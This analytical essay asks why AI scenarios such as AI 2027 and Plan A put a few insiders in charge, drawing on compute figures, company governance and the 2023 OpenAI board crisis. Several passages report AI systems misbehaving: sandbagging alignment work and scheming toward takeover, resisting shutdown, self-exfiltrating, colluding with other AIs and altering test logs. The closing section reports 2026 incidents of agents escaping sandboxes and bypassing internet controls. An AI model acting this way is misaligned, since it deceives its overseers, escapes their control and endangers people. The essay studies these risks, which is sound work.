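# Why AI scenario writers centre a few elite insiders as decision-makers

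## What does it mean for an AI scenario to centre a few insiders?

An AI scenario is a dated, step-by-step story of how AI development could go, written to inform forecasting or policy. Many such stories end in catastrophe, and in many of those the outcome depends on what a handful of company executives and government officials decide. There are several competing explanations for why writers tell the story this way. Comparing them requires defining some terms first, because people use "scenario" loosely and mean different things when they complain that a scenario "centres" the powerful.

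### Scenarios, forecasts and policy papers

Scenario writing is older than the AI debate. *Scenarios in Computing Research* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025) places its origins in the military and policy planning of the 1950s, and describes a scenario as an account of a possible future that a reader can trace back to current events, trends and policies. EFRAG, which drafts the European Union's standards for corporate sustainability reporting, defines scenarios more strictly in its glossary, as "neither predictions nor forecasts".

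Barnett and colleagues repeat a common division of scenarios into predictive ones (what will happen?), explorative ones (what can happen?) and normative ones (how can we reach a given target?). AI scenarios of all three types exist. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote *AI 2027* as a best guess, repeatedly asking what would happen next. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI Possible Futures* explores five worlds, from a new slump in AI progress to an "intelligence explosion" in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves. Kokotajlo's group later published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Lawfare, an outlet on law and national security, presents as a policy recommendation.

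A forecast, in the narrow sense, is a probability or a date. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that language models drafted and the authors checked, cite a survey in which AI researchers gave a 50 percent chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2047. They explain that officials make so little use of such numbers because an official who hears that an event has a 20 percent chance of happening learns almost nothing about whether a particular action would change that chance.

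Unlike a number, a scenario shows the reader somebody acting and what follows. But the added detail makes the whole story less likely to come true. If a story has ten steps, each 80 percent likely given the steps before it, the chance that all ten happen is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11 percent, and published scenarios make far more than ten claims. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, accepts this. In jasmi.news' *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, he called the probability of literally that scenario happening extremely small. His co-author Eli Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that vague claims are more likely to be true, but that working through events in detail has value even when a particular hypothesis is unlikely.

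A sensible reader therefore keeps a scenario's general pattern, meaning which kinds of event lead to which others and who gets to decide, rather than its exact months. This makes the cast (the people and bodies whose choices the scenario shows, and the role the writer gives each) one of the things a reader is most likely to remember. The cast may also persuade more than it should. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, concedes in *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* that a scenario does not make clear which parts its writers feel sure of, since nobody writes "then, with 38% probability" in the middle of a story. The group adds that people rate easily imagined events as more likely, an effect psychologists call the simulation heuristic. This effect applies as much to vivid portrayals of people, such as chief executives, as to those of machines.

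The writer of a policy paper can also argue for a measure in general terms and stop there, whereas a scenario writer has to describe what happens next. For example, the AI Futures Project takes the slogan "beat China in an AGI race" (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly an AI system that can do most human intellectual work) and asks what the winner does during the year it stays ahead. But a busy official can take in a page of principles at a glance, but not a story.

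### Misalignment, takeover and branch points

The catastrophe in these stories usually comes about through misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals that its developers did not intend. Developers train modern AI systems by rewarding the outputs they like, rather than writing out the systems' behaviour rule by rule. Misalignment can be hard to see from outside. A system that researchers reward for honest-looking answers may become honest, or it may become good at producing answers that pass their checks, and both would look the same on those checks. The Centre for Future Generations therefore considers the problem solved only when a method reliably makes AI systems share their developer's goals, even when people can no longer give the systems accurate feedback.

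An AI takeover is an outcome in which AI systems, not people, control what happens to humanity. Writers can depict it as happening through a war or, without violence, through a long series of delegations to AI that nobody can reverse.

A branch point is the moment in a scenario when different choices lead to different endings. In an invented example, a frontier developer (a company that builds the most capable AI systems of its time) has a new system that does most of the company's research. The safety team finds that the system has altered the logs of its tests, possibly because of a bug. The chief executive can return to last year's model, which nobody suspects, and let a rival take the lead, or she can patch the logging and keep the new system running to stay ahead. If she returns to the old model, the team finds the fault and a sounder system follows some months later. If she keeps the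 new one, later systems inherit the fault, and by the time anyone can prove it, the company can no longer switch them off.

The AI Futures Project poses much the same dilemma for a fictional American company with a Chinese competitor two months behind it.

### Three senses of "centring"

An insider is someone who works or has worked at a leading AI company or in the policy circle around it. The claim that a scenario centres insiders can be weak or very strong, and the Thursday story shows how much the two versions differ.

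A scenario can centre an insider by showing her make a choice. For example, it might follow a chief executive as she reads a memo about a fault in her company's AI system and decides to stop developing it. Showing her choice doesn't establish that it affects the outcome. If a rival company's system has the same fault and the rival continues the week after she stops, the world ends up where it would have been anyway, even though her scene fills two pages.

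In one sense, a scenario centres insiders when its ending depends on their choice. A branch point creates this dependence by construction, without a scene or characters. The whole outcome may depend on a single line such as "the committee voted six to four to continue". The Centre for Future Generations built its futures without characters. Its staff picked nine yes-or-no conditions, including whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold and whether one developer leads the rest by a year or more. From the 512 possible combinations, they removed those they judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest. A great deal in such a world could still depend on one company's leadership, even though no leader appears in the description.

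The strongest sense is exclusion, where nobody else has a choice that matters. The Thursday story could mention the engineers who keep the system running, the board that can dismiss the chief executive, the firm that rents her its data centres, a court, a legislature and several million voters, and still let none of them change the ending. The AI Futures Project argues for something like this in the case of legal liability. The group grants that a liability law might have prevented some risky releases earlier on, but says it does not help when a company must choose between continuing with a suspect system and giving up its lead. That may be true of that moment, but it is less clearly true of the whole story, because whether outsiders had a choice that mattered depends on how early the writer starts. A law that slowed the company two years before could have kept it out of the dilemma.

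A scenario can leave the public out of its core conditions without assuming that the public is powerless. The Centre for Future Generations left public backlash, defined as more than 70 percent of American, European and Chinese citizens wanting to shut down AI progress, out of its nine core conditions because it treated backlash as an upstream cause. Backlash would make an international safety agreement more likely and could halt the building of ever larger systems.

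A scenario can also give nobody a choice. In Reboot's *The future is constructed not predicted*, critics of *AI 2027* object that it presents the near future as "basically inevitable" and does not draw attention to points of leverage for human agency. The charge of inevitability fits poorly with a scenario that has two alternative endings. It also differs from the charge of favouring elites, since in an inevitable future chief executives have no more choice than voters.

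### Four explanations and what each predicts

The simplest explanation is that a few people do make the decisions, and the writers describe what they see. If so, small groups should have started, stopped and released the most advanced systems in recent years, and boards, courts, investors, employees and governments should seldom have overruled them. The central characters should also change when power shifts. If a government took over the companies, for example, later scenarios should show government officials making the key decisions. Writers with no ties to the industry, using other methods, should centre much the same people. Repeated cases in which others promptly reversed an executive's decision would count against this explanation.

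Writers may also centre a few insiders because of the narrative form. Stories need protagonists and a moment when things could go either way, and slow, scattered causes are hard to narrate. If so, the same writers' models, tables and technical appendices should contain far fewer decisive individuals than their narratives do, and drafts should focus more on individuals as they move from notes to finished prose. But the need for a protagonist does not by itself explain the choice of a chief executive. Kokotajlo recalls a workshop on AI futures where he wrote a timeline with dates while many other participants wrote something nearer to ordinary fiction, such as a day in the life of a woman in 2035 who talks to her AI husband. She works as a protagonist, but she cannot plausibly save or doom the species, and a writer who wants a character who can will look for someone with power. The storytelling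 explanation therefore depends partly on the concentration explanation.

A third possibility is that the writers and their readers are insiders. People write about settings they know, for readers they hope to persuade. If this explains the pattern, the choice of decision-makers should vary with the writers' careers. Former company staff would put the decision in the company, former officials would put it in the White House, and a trade unionist or a judge would choose deciders that neither group had thought of. Scenarios should be most detailed about the places where their writers have worked, and the decisive roles should tend to go to the kind of person the writers want as a reader. General scenario practice gives this some support. According to *Polyscene* (2026), analysts typically convene a small group of experts who choose the drivers of change and write three to five narratives, so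 some futures never get explored. *SE Gyges response to AI 2027* makes the point about insiders' perspective more bluntly, saying that from anywhere further away from OpenAI, one disagreement "looks like jockeying for minor changes to OpenAI's bureaucracy".

Finally, the writers may hold a theory of history in which elites decide. Great-man theory credits the personal qualities of exceptional individuals, while elite theory credits the small group in the top positions, whoever its members are. Writers who hold either theory should explain past events the same way they explain future ones, and should defend their choice of characters with historical cases. On the great-man view, a different chief executive could mean a different ending to the scenario. An elite theorist would expect her replacement to do about the same, and would expect a different ending only if another body, such as a parliament,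 made the decision. If the writers credit markets and institutions for every earlier technology but still build their AI stories around five people, their theory of history is not the reason.

These predictions overlap, so some evidence that looks impressive is weak. If twenty scenarios all show the same cast, the cause could be concentrated power, or it could be that the twenty writers know one another. Sarma and colleagues observe that forecasting communities and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead to correlated errors. Agreement within such a circle is weaker evidence than one outsider independently reaching the same answer, or one well-documented decision. Both explanations can also be true, because if few people hold power, few have seen it up close, and those few are the most likely to write about it.

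Explaining why a writer chose a cast does not show that the cast is wrong. Suppose a retired ship's officer sets nearly all of his novel about a sinking on the bridge. His career explains the setting, but to find out whether the captain's order sank the ship, one would have to examine the hull, the weather and the findings of the inquiry. His career does affect how much a reader can infer from the novel alone. If he would have set it on the bridge whatever had caused the sinking, the setting is no evidence about the cause. Likewise, a scenario's cast is evidence of where power lies only to the extent that its writer would have chosen a different cast if power lay elsewhere.

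## Who decides the outcome in the best-known scenarios?

It is easiest to judge a scenario's cast one actor at a time. An actor *decides* when their choice changes the course of the story, and *can block* when they could stop or undo someone else's choice. An actor *presses* when they try to sway the deciders by arguing, protesting, voting or leaking, but must then wait for the deciders to act. The rest are *absent*, meaning that none of their choices affects the ending, even if the writer mentions them. The same person can press in one chapter and block in the next.

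### How *AI 2027* arrives at a vote

Kokotajlo and colleagues built their plot around OpenBrain, a fictional American frontier developer whose competitors start three to nine months behind it, and DeepCent, its Chinese rival. OpenBrain uses its AI systems to speed up AI research, with each one (Agent-1, Agent-2 and so on) helping to build the next, and it keeps the best of them to itself. By January 2027, Chinese spies know what Agent-2 can do, but officially only about 250 people do: 200 OpenBrain employees, ten of whom work on alignment, and 50 federal officials.

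In February a staffer sends the President a memo with options ranging from business as usual to nationalising OpenBrain. The President defers to advisers from the tech industry, who oppose nationalisation, and only adds security requirements to OpenBrain's contract with the Department of Defense. China then steals Agent-2.

In AI 2027, OpenBrain stays on good terms with the executive branch because it is "basically the only actor that can stop them ...". In a footnote, the writers say they consider Congress and the courts too slow, too divided or deferential to the President, and too poorly informed. The rest of the plot depends on this claim, but the writers don't argue for it.

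The crisis comes in September 2027 with Agent-4, which does AI research better than any human. It is misaligned: it likes succeeding at tasks and pushing AI research forward, and treats the rules OpenBrain gave it as a nuisance. Agent-3, the older system that monitors it, finds that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 makes them better at some alignment work, which suggests Agent-4 has been deliberately doing that work badly. Tools that read Agent-4's internal states also keep picking up thoughts about deception and AI takeover. The safety team circulates a memo asking the company to shelve Agent-4, go back to Agent-3, and build something more transparent. The leadership is interested, but the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is two months behind.

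In October somebody leaks the memo to the *New York Times*, and the public learns of Agent-4. The White House, already nervous about the speed of progress and OpenBrain's growing power, expands its contract with the company to set up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials. At the scenario's branch point, the worried researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. Other researchers and executives reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that a slowdown would give up America's lead. The chief executive pretends to be neutral and proposes more safety training and better monitoring, which would let the company continue at almost full speed.

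### Two votes and the choices after them

In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain applies quick fixes that make the warning signs go away, and Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4 rather than the company.

People get one more chance to decide in November, when China's General Secretary, frightened by his own safety experts, offers large concessions in exchange for a treaty to pause AI development. Most Americans favour talks, but OpenBrain's leaders ask the President why he would stop while he is winning, and he agrees with them. The scenario places humanity's last plausible chance of keeping control in December. After that, the AI systems decide. Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart arrange a sham peace treaty between their two countries, and in mid-2030 the joint successor they designed kills almost everyone.

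In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way because of immense public pressure and the members' own fear of misalignment. OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory that copies of Agent-4 use to coordinate, and brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers. The researchers question isolated copies one by one and catch them in contradictory lies, which gives the leadership enough evidence to shut the system down. According to a footnote, most people would have needed far less evidence.

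OpenBrain loses its lead because of the slowdown, and the President steps in to restore it. He uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets presidents direct private industry for national defence, to close the advanced AI projects of the five trailing American companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20 to 50 percent. According to another footnote, this is politically and legally possible only because the heads of the five companies cooperate, when they could have sued or held out for an enormous price. They take places in the new leadership structure, and the committee grows to between five and ten technology executives and as many government officials, now including the President.

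He makes his biggest choice in February 2028. OpenBrain's new system, Safer-3, sets out three strategies for him: hold back and let China overtake, race hard enough to crush China, or make a deal. After consulting his advisers and the committee, he chooses the race, with the slogan "We win, they lose", which the writers borrowed from the investor Marc Andreessen. The "slowdown ending" therefore includes only quite a short slowdown. The two countries do reach a treaty that summer, but their AI systems negotiate it, and the Chinese system secretly betrays its own government. Humanity survives and becomes very rich under a world government that the United States controls.

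### What everyone else does in *AI 2027*

Many people outside the committee appear in the story, and most of them are angry. Ten thousand protesters march in Washington in late 2026. By July 2027, 60 percent of Americans disapprove of OpenBrain and 25 percent approve. After the leak, Congress subpoenas officials, executives and alignment team members, many legislators say stopping AI is their top priority, and a fifth of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem.

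All of this happens before the story splits, so the same backlash precedes opposite votes in the two endings. The writers name public pressure as a cause of the decision to slow down, but they don't treat it as sufficient. Congress has little more influence. In the slowdown ending it passes some payments for displaced workers, comparable to the ones Americans received during the COVID pandemic.

America's allies mostly know too little to apply pressure. OpenBrain had promised to share its models with Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests them, before deploying them. But the company counted only external deployment, so Britain learns nothing about the systems OpenBrain uses in-house. When the truth becomes public, European leaders hold summits to demand a pause, which India, Israel, Russia and China support. OpenBrain's American competitors had also called for immediate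 regulation in July to slow the company down, but by then it had the President's backing.

Employees have more influence than any other group outside the leadership. One of them leaks the memo. When the White House considers replacing the chief executive with somebody it trusts, staff protest so intensely that it backs off. But the man they protect goes on to argue for continuing at almost full speed. In the 2028 election, the committee gives both parties equal access to its AI, partly out of principle and partly because members know that somebody might blow the whistle. But the security clearances of May 2027 had already let the company sideline or fire staff who sympathised with AI safety, because they might leak.

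Voters do get an election. It is not about who controls the AI, although the opposition candidate wants to put the systems under Congress. The Vice President replies that Congress would be too slow, which mostly satisfies the public, and he wins.

Insiders decide the outcome largely because the story moves so fast. About a month passes between the leak and the vote, which gives Congress time to issue a subpoena but not to pass a law. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that AI becomes so important in the projection that it flattens everything else, and "the history of the world becomes the history of AI". If the same events took five years, Congress would have time to legislate.

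### Other scenarios, other deciders

A 2026 story about competing AIs, written in a research programme with help from Kokotajlo's group, tests part of this. It keeps the same timeline but gives OpenBrain two American rivals only a month behind it, and Agent-4 fights back when it expects the company to shut it down. The writers also assume a somewhat more competent government.

Congress does more in this scenario. After one company's AI removes a safety check from a hospital's medication software, four intensive-care patients die and people protest in several states. Congress then requires AI companies to hand over their most advanced models for national security testing and funds research on controlling AI. When the memo about Agent-4 leaks, the President orders Agent-4 and a rival company's system, Elara-3, to test each other for misalignment. Based on the results, he orders OpenBrain to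 shut Agent-4 down, without a committee vote, and then moves most of OpenBrain's computing power to the rival.

But Agent-4 has already helped Chinese hackers steal a copy of itself. It publishes itself on the internet and writes to the leaders of dozens of countries, offering help against American dominance. Over a dozen governments, including those of India and Brazil, start to use it. Washington has to offer its closest allies votes on certain high-stakes decisions, and Iran attacks an American company's data centre in the United Arab Emirates. Many more states make important choices than in *AI 2027*, but in the end three AI systems agree to divide the resources of space among themselves. Elara-3 reports the bargain to the White House, which accepts it and tells almost no one else.

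The decision-makers therefore change when the writers change who has the technology. This is some evidence that the writers don't centre the same few people out of habit, although the President still appears at the end.

The AI Futures Project published the policy recommendation *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026. In its story, decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence (AI far beyond the best humans at almost everything) from 2030 to 2040. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027* and contributed some text to the new scenario, retells the plot in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), but stresses that the opinions there are his own.

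After several alarming incidents, a wise American president proposes joint regulation to China, and China agrees. The two countries take control of the supply of new AI chips, trace an estimated 98.5 percent of the existing ones, and move them to data centres that each side can inspect. Companies keep training AI systems under a capability ceiling that the two governments raise together. In the mid-2030s the governments hold the ceiling at roughly the level of the best human experts and use those systems to work on alignment. Around 2040, once they are very sure of the results, people hand the AI systems what Alexander calls the sovereignty layer of government, such as the final say over launching nuclear weapons, while human politicians still make policy.

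Other countries join as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers" in return for access to the AI and a share of the wealth. Alexander explains that their consent isn't strictly necessary, since no other country can do much with AI. Voters matter in the middle of the story, when they respond to mass job losses with a "citizen's dividend", but they don't choose the treaty.

*Plan A* assumes that America makes only good choices, while everyone else behaves as the writers think they really would. The writers considered whether China would sign the deal, and concluded that it might, since it would be losing the race and could prefer an enforced tie. But they assumed a president wise enough to propose it, so the scenario shows what such a president could achieve and is no evidence that one person in that office would settle the matter. One reader, commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement,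 made a similar objection. He doubted that politicians would come to see AI policy and rivalry with China as one problem by 2028, and thought a government that did would probably seize the AI companies, an option he could not find in the scenario.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had predicted something closer to that in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected the American government to draw the leading companies into a national project by about 2027 or 2028, because he could not imagine the state leaving superintelligence to a start-up. The essay is an argument and has no branch point, but it is clear enough that national security officials and a few hundred researchers, working in secret, would make the decisions. Kokotajlo and colleagues link to the essay when they describe their slowdown ending as a way of muddling through.

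*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, includes a story in which a fictional company trains an AI system that escapes its control, copies itself to computers elsewhere, acquires money and human helpers, and eventually causes human extinction. The human decision that matters comes before the story gets going, when the company builds the system. After that, no committee chooses between two futures, because the company's staff don't realise there is a choice to make. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to ban such projects everywhere, and they ask ordinary readers to press for a ban.

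The table gives each actor's role in the four storylines with the fullest casts. "Decides" means that the actor settles at least one turn of the plot, but not necessarily all of them.

| Actor | *AI 2027*, race ending | *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | Story of competing AIs | *Plan A*, as Astral Codex Ten retells it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders of the top US company | Decide, on the committee | Decide, on the committee | Decide until the President overrules them | Absent as deciders; they train AI under the ceiling |
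| US President and officials | Decide: officials vote, President refuses a pause | Decide: officials vote, President takes over rivals' computing power and chooses to race | Decide: President shuts down Agent-4, White House accepts the AIs' bargain | Decide: President proposes the treaty |
| Rival US companies | Press for regulation, too late | Can block the takeover of their computing power, but cooperate | Decide: two of them merge | Absent as deciders |
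| Safety staff and other employees | Press; can block the chief executive's removal | Same, and the threat of a leak protects the election | Press: they write and leak the memo | Absent |
| Congress | Presses: subpoenas | Presses: subpoenas, payments to workers | Decides on compulsory testing, not on the ending | Absent |
| Chinese leadership | Presses for a pause | Decides to trust a flawed system, then signs a treaty | Decides: uses and then freezes Agent-4, signs a treaty | Decides: agrees to the treaty |
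| Other countries | Press: summits | Press: summits | Decide whether to host Agent-4 | Observers with hardly a vote |
| Public | Presses, without success | Presses; one stated cause of the vote | Presses: protests | Decides on the dividend, not the treaty |
| AI systems | Decide from about the end of 2027 | Decide the terms of the 2028 treaty | Decide: escape, then divide up space | Decide on matters such as nuclear launch from about 2040 |

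The American President or his officials make decisions in all four scenarios, and so do the AI systems. The role of company leaders varies more. The President can overrule them in the competing-AIs story, and in *Plan A* they must follow rules that two governments set. The complaint that these scenarios put chief executives in charge of the world therefore applies mostly to *AI 2027*.

### Showing rule by a few is not the same as recommending it

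Kokotajlo and colleagues have reservations about the slowdown ending, which critics can easily read as happy because humanity survives and gets rich. In a footnote to the race ending, they borrow a term from C. S. Lewis's essay *The Abolition of Man*, which describes a future group of "Conditioners" able to "cut out all posterity in what shape they please". According to the footnote, the Conditioners are Agent-4 and its Chinese counterpart in the race ending, and the Oversight Committee in the slowdown ending. The ten or twenty people who run the better future thus have the same role in the story as the machines that exterminate everyone in the worse one.

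In the slowdown text, some committee members begin to fantasise about taking over the world soon after the committee takes control. An executive might think he has to act before the President makes the AI systems personally loyal to the White House, while the President might think that nobody voted for the CEO. None of them acts on these fantasies, partly for moral reasons and partly because they fear that their allies or the AI systems would betray them.

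An appendix on power grabs explains how someone could seize power. A person who controlled the AI systems would also control any army of drones those systems designed and piloted. He could replace subordinates with AI systems that never refuse an order, or give his political rivals subtly bad advice. If he trained the AI systems to be secretly loyal to him, they could build the same loyalty into their successors, until loyal systems ran the government and the armed forces. The appendix also lists safeguards, such as training AI systems to follow the law, giving many people access to the same capabilities, and having many people monitor the most powerful systems.

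Another appendix covers who rules after 2030. The writers think the committee could not keep holding all the hard power while leaving democratic politics alone. Sooner or later people would notice and demand that it give up the power, and it would have to do so or end democracy. The writers find both outcomes plausible. Congress could do little against a united committee with every AI system in government, industry and the army on its side. It could play a real part only if the committee split, so even a return to democracy would depend on a disagreement among a few insiders.

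*AI 2027* says in two appendices that its slowdown ending is not a recommendation, though its writers think the vote to slow down was the better one. They add that the ending relies on optimistic technical assumptions, luck, and virtuous people winning power struggles. Rodriguez and Cox took the same view of the slowdown ending when they introduced a 2026 podcast episode about *Plan A*, summarising the scenario's two endings as human extinction and an irreversible concentration of power.

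*Plan A* differs because its writers recommend what happens in it. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan would slow research, force AI companies to be more transparent, and spread power across more companies and countries. The aim is to prevent rule by a committee, but the first step still depends on two governments, and in Alexander's account most other countries have little say. A reader could support the plan's goal but object to who decides, for instance by asking why Indian or Brazilian voters should accept a treaty that two other countries wrote.

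The texts don't support the accusation that these writers admire powerful insiders, at least in the case of *AI 2027*. A stronger criticism is that the writers may overestimate how easily a few insiders could take control. A writer who warns that ten people may end up ruling the world believes that ten people could, and that Congress, courts, voters and foreign governments would not stop them in time. A reader can doubt this while sharing the writers' dislike of the outcome.

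## Are decisions about the most advanced AI really in a few hands?

The simplest defence of the scenario writers is that a few insiders really do make the decisions, and by October 2026 there is enough of a record to check. "A few hands" could mean that a few companies have most of the computing power, that a few people have the legal right to choose who runs those companies, or that a few people have actually made the decisions that mattered, regardless of who owns the shares. Any one of these can be true without the others. For example, Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI computing power, but about half of that goes to its cloud business, where outside customers decide what much of it is used for.

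### Who has the computing power

Training and running advanced AI systems takes huge numbers of specialised chips, which analysts count in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip. The fullest public estimates of who uses them come from *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources going into AI. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100 equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's frontier lab 1.0 million, and Elon Musk's xAI, now called SpaceXAI, 0.6 million.

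The ranking of the top developers is uncertain, since DeepMind's figure could be anywhere from about 1 million to 2.5 million. Developers rarely disclose how many chips they use, so Epoch AI infers the totals in *AI Chip Users* (2026) from electrical capacity, spending and press reports. Epoch has also covered only American developers so far, which leaves out the Chinese companies that feature in every scenario.

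In *AI 2027*, one company is well ahead of the rest and has a fifth of the world's AI computing power even before the President intervenes. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent at the end of 2025, and the five frontier labs together probably used less than half. The rest went to smaller AI companies, to systems like the ones that choose what people see on Instagram, and to AI for images, biology and robotics.

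Computing power may quickly become more concentrated. OpenAI roughly quadrupled its computing power in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's total tripled in 2025. In a deliberately naive illustration from Epoch AI, two companies that start with 20 percent between them and grow a third faster than everyone else double their share in two and a half years and hold about 80 percent after five. But those two companies would be fierce competitors, and for one of them to reach half, it would probably need the sort of help that OpenBrain gets from the President in AI 2027.

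By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the computing power they use. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the specialist firm CoreWeave, and Anthropic rents mainly from Amazon and Google.

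In 2026 Anthropic also agreed to rent the whole of Colossus 1, a data centre that xAI had built in Memphis. It pays SpaceX, which bought xAI in February, $1.25 billion a month for computing power, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). So Anthropic depends on two direct competitors, Google and SpaceX, for computing power. SpaceX also depends on Anthropic, since three months of the contract come to $3.75 billion and SpaceX's entire revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was $4.69 billion. Musk could presumably find a way to stop serving Anthropic, but SpaceX would lose a lot of revenue.

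Capital spending is even more lopsided. After the first quarter of 2026, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion that year, 77 percent more than in 2025, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). Amazon later raised its plan to about $220 billion, and Alphabet to between $195 billion and $205 billion. OpenAI, by comparison, committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026.

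The distribution of money and machines partly supports the first explanation. Perhaps ten companies have enough of these resources to matter, which is very few compared with most industries. But several of the largest owners, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, hardly appear among the scenarios' decision-makers, even though two of the leading developers could not operate without them.

### Who can choose the people in charge

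Formal control is more concentrated than computing power, and in some companies one person holds it. Meta and Alphabet have two classes of voting shares, one with ten votes per share and one with a single vote. Mark Zuckerberg owns nearly all of Meta's ten-vote shares, which gave him 60.8 percent of the votes in April 2026, according to Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026). His economic stake is only about 13 percent, according to the British pension investor Railpen's *Pre-declaration* (2026).

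At Meta's annual meeting in May 2026, a shareholder proposal about the company's two-class share structure got 26.5 percent of the vote, according to corpgov's *Meta AGM Results*. It failed, but if Zuckerberg voted all his shares against it, as the board recommended, at least two-thirds of the other votes were in favour. A proposal about oversight of the data Meta uses for AI got 10.2 percent.

At Alphabet, the two founders together hold a majority of the votes. The company's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026) reports 27.4 percent for Larry Page and 25.3 percent for Sergey Brin. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, has less than 1 percent. A scenario that made Google's chief executive the decision-maker would give the role to someone the founders can replace.

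Musk has more control than any of them. He had 85.1 percent of the votes in SpaceX before it sold shares to the public in June 2026, and SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the prospectus for the sale, put his share afterwards at about 82 percent. The holders of the ten-vote shares, most of which are his, also elect a majority of the directors, which CII (2026) put at 51 percent of the board. The Council of Institutional Investors (CII), which represents large shareholders, complained in a letter to SpaceX that this right lasts as long as any of those shares exist. Mint's *How SpaceX's IPO cements Elon Musk's grip on the company* describes him as nearly impossible to fire.

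OpenAI and Anthropic tried to arrange things differently. In October 2025, OpenAI restructured as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must also weigh a public purpose. A non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the shares and the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. Microsoft received about 27 percent without that right. However, nearly the same people, including chief executive Sam Altman, sat on the boards of the foundation and the company, so the people who could dismiss the company's directors were mostly those directors themselves.

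Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group of trustees with no financial stake in the company. They hold a special class of shares that lets them elect some of its directors, and the company designed this right to grow in stages until they can elect a majority of the board. However, Anthropic also lets a large enough supermajority of its ordinary shareholders change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

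| Developer | Computing power in use, end of 2025, in millions of H100 equivalents (90% range), from Epoch AI | Who can choose most of the board |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) | The OpenAI Foundation's directors |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 (1.01–2.55) | Page and Brin, if they agree |
| Anthropic | 1.19 (0.84–1.72) | The Trust, once its rights have fully taken effect; shareholders can change them |
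| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 (0.61–1.64) | Zuckerberg |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 (0.55–0.70) | Musk |

Counting the founders, the Foundation's directors and Anthropic's trustees, about twenty people have final formal authority over the five best-equipped American developers. The enlarged Oversight Committee in *AI 2027* is about the same size. Unlike the committee, these twenty don't meet as a group, and most have power only over their own company.

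### The weekend when OpenAI's board lost

Formal control is only a prediction about who will win if there is a fight. In November 2023 there was one.

On Friday 17 November, four of the six members of OpenAI's board removed Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They also removed Greg Brockman, the company's president, as chair of the board, and he then resigned from the company. The directors had the right to do this. OpenAI was then a non-profit that controlled a for-profit company, and its board answered to no shareholders. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no seat on the board.

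Microsoft quickly offered to hire Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to join them unless the board resigned. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and one of the four directors who had voted against Altman, also signed. The employees had several reasons, including a planned sale of their shares that would be worth a great deal to them if the company survived. Within five days of the dismissal, OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a mostly new board.

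This episode counts against the view that whoever has the legal right decides. The directors could dismiss the chief executive but could not then keep the company together, because it depended largely on staff who could leave and a partner that could give them computers to work on. The episode also gives little support to the view that power is widely spread. Congress, the courts and the public played no part. A large investor and several hundred highly paid specialists overruled the board and put one executive back in charge.

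*AI 2027* contains a similar scene, in which staff protests stop the White House from replacing OpenBrain's chief executive. Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's writers, was still working at OpenAI in November 2023, so the scene may be based on what he saw.

### Pauses and an accord in 2026

Events came closest to the scenarios' branch points in the summer and autumn of 2026. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to release. In this kind of training, developers reward a model for successful attempts at a task. According to its own *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August.

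On 20 September, an agent (a model that takes actions by itself) got past the controls on its internet access during training and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, and by 25 September it had said it would pause all other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. The Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), linked the pause to that agent, but the Associated Press linked it to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed American government websites. Three days later Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

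Anthropic also had incidents. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), it announced that it had halted cybersecurity evaluations by outside parties and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

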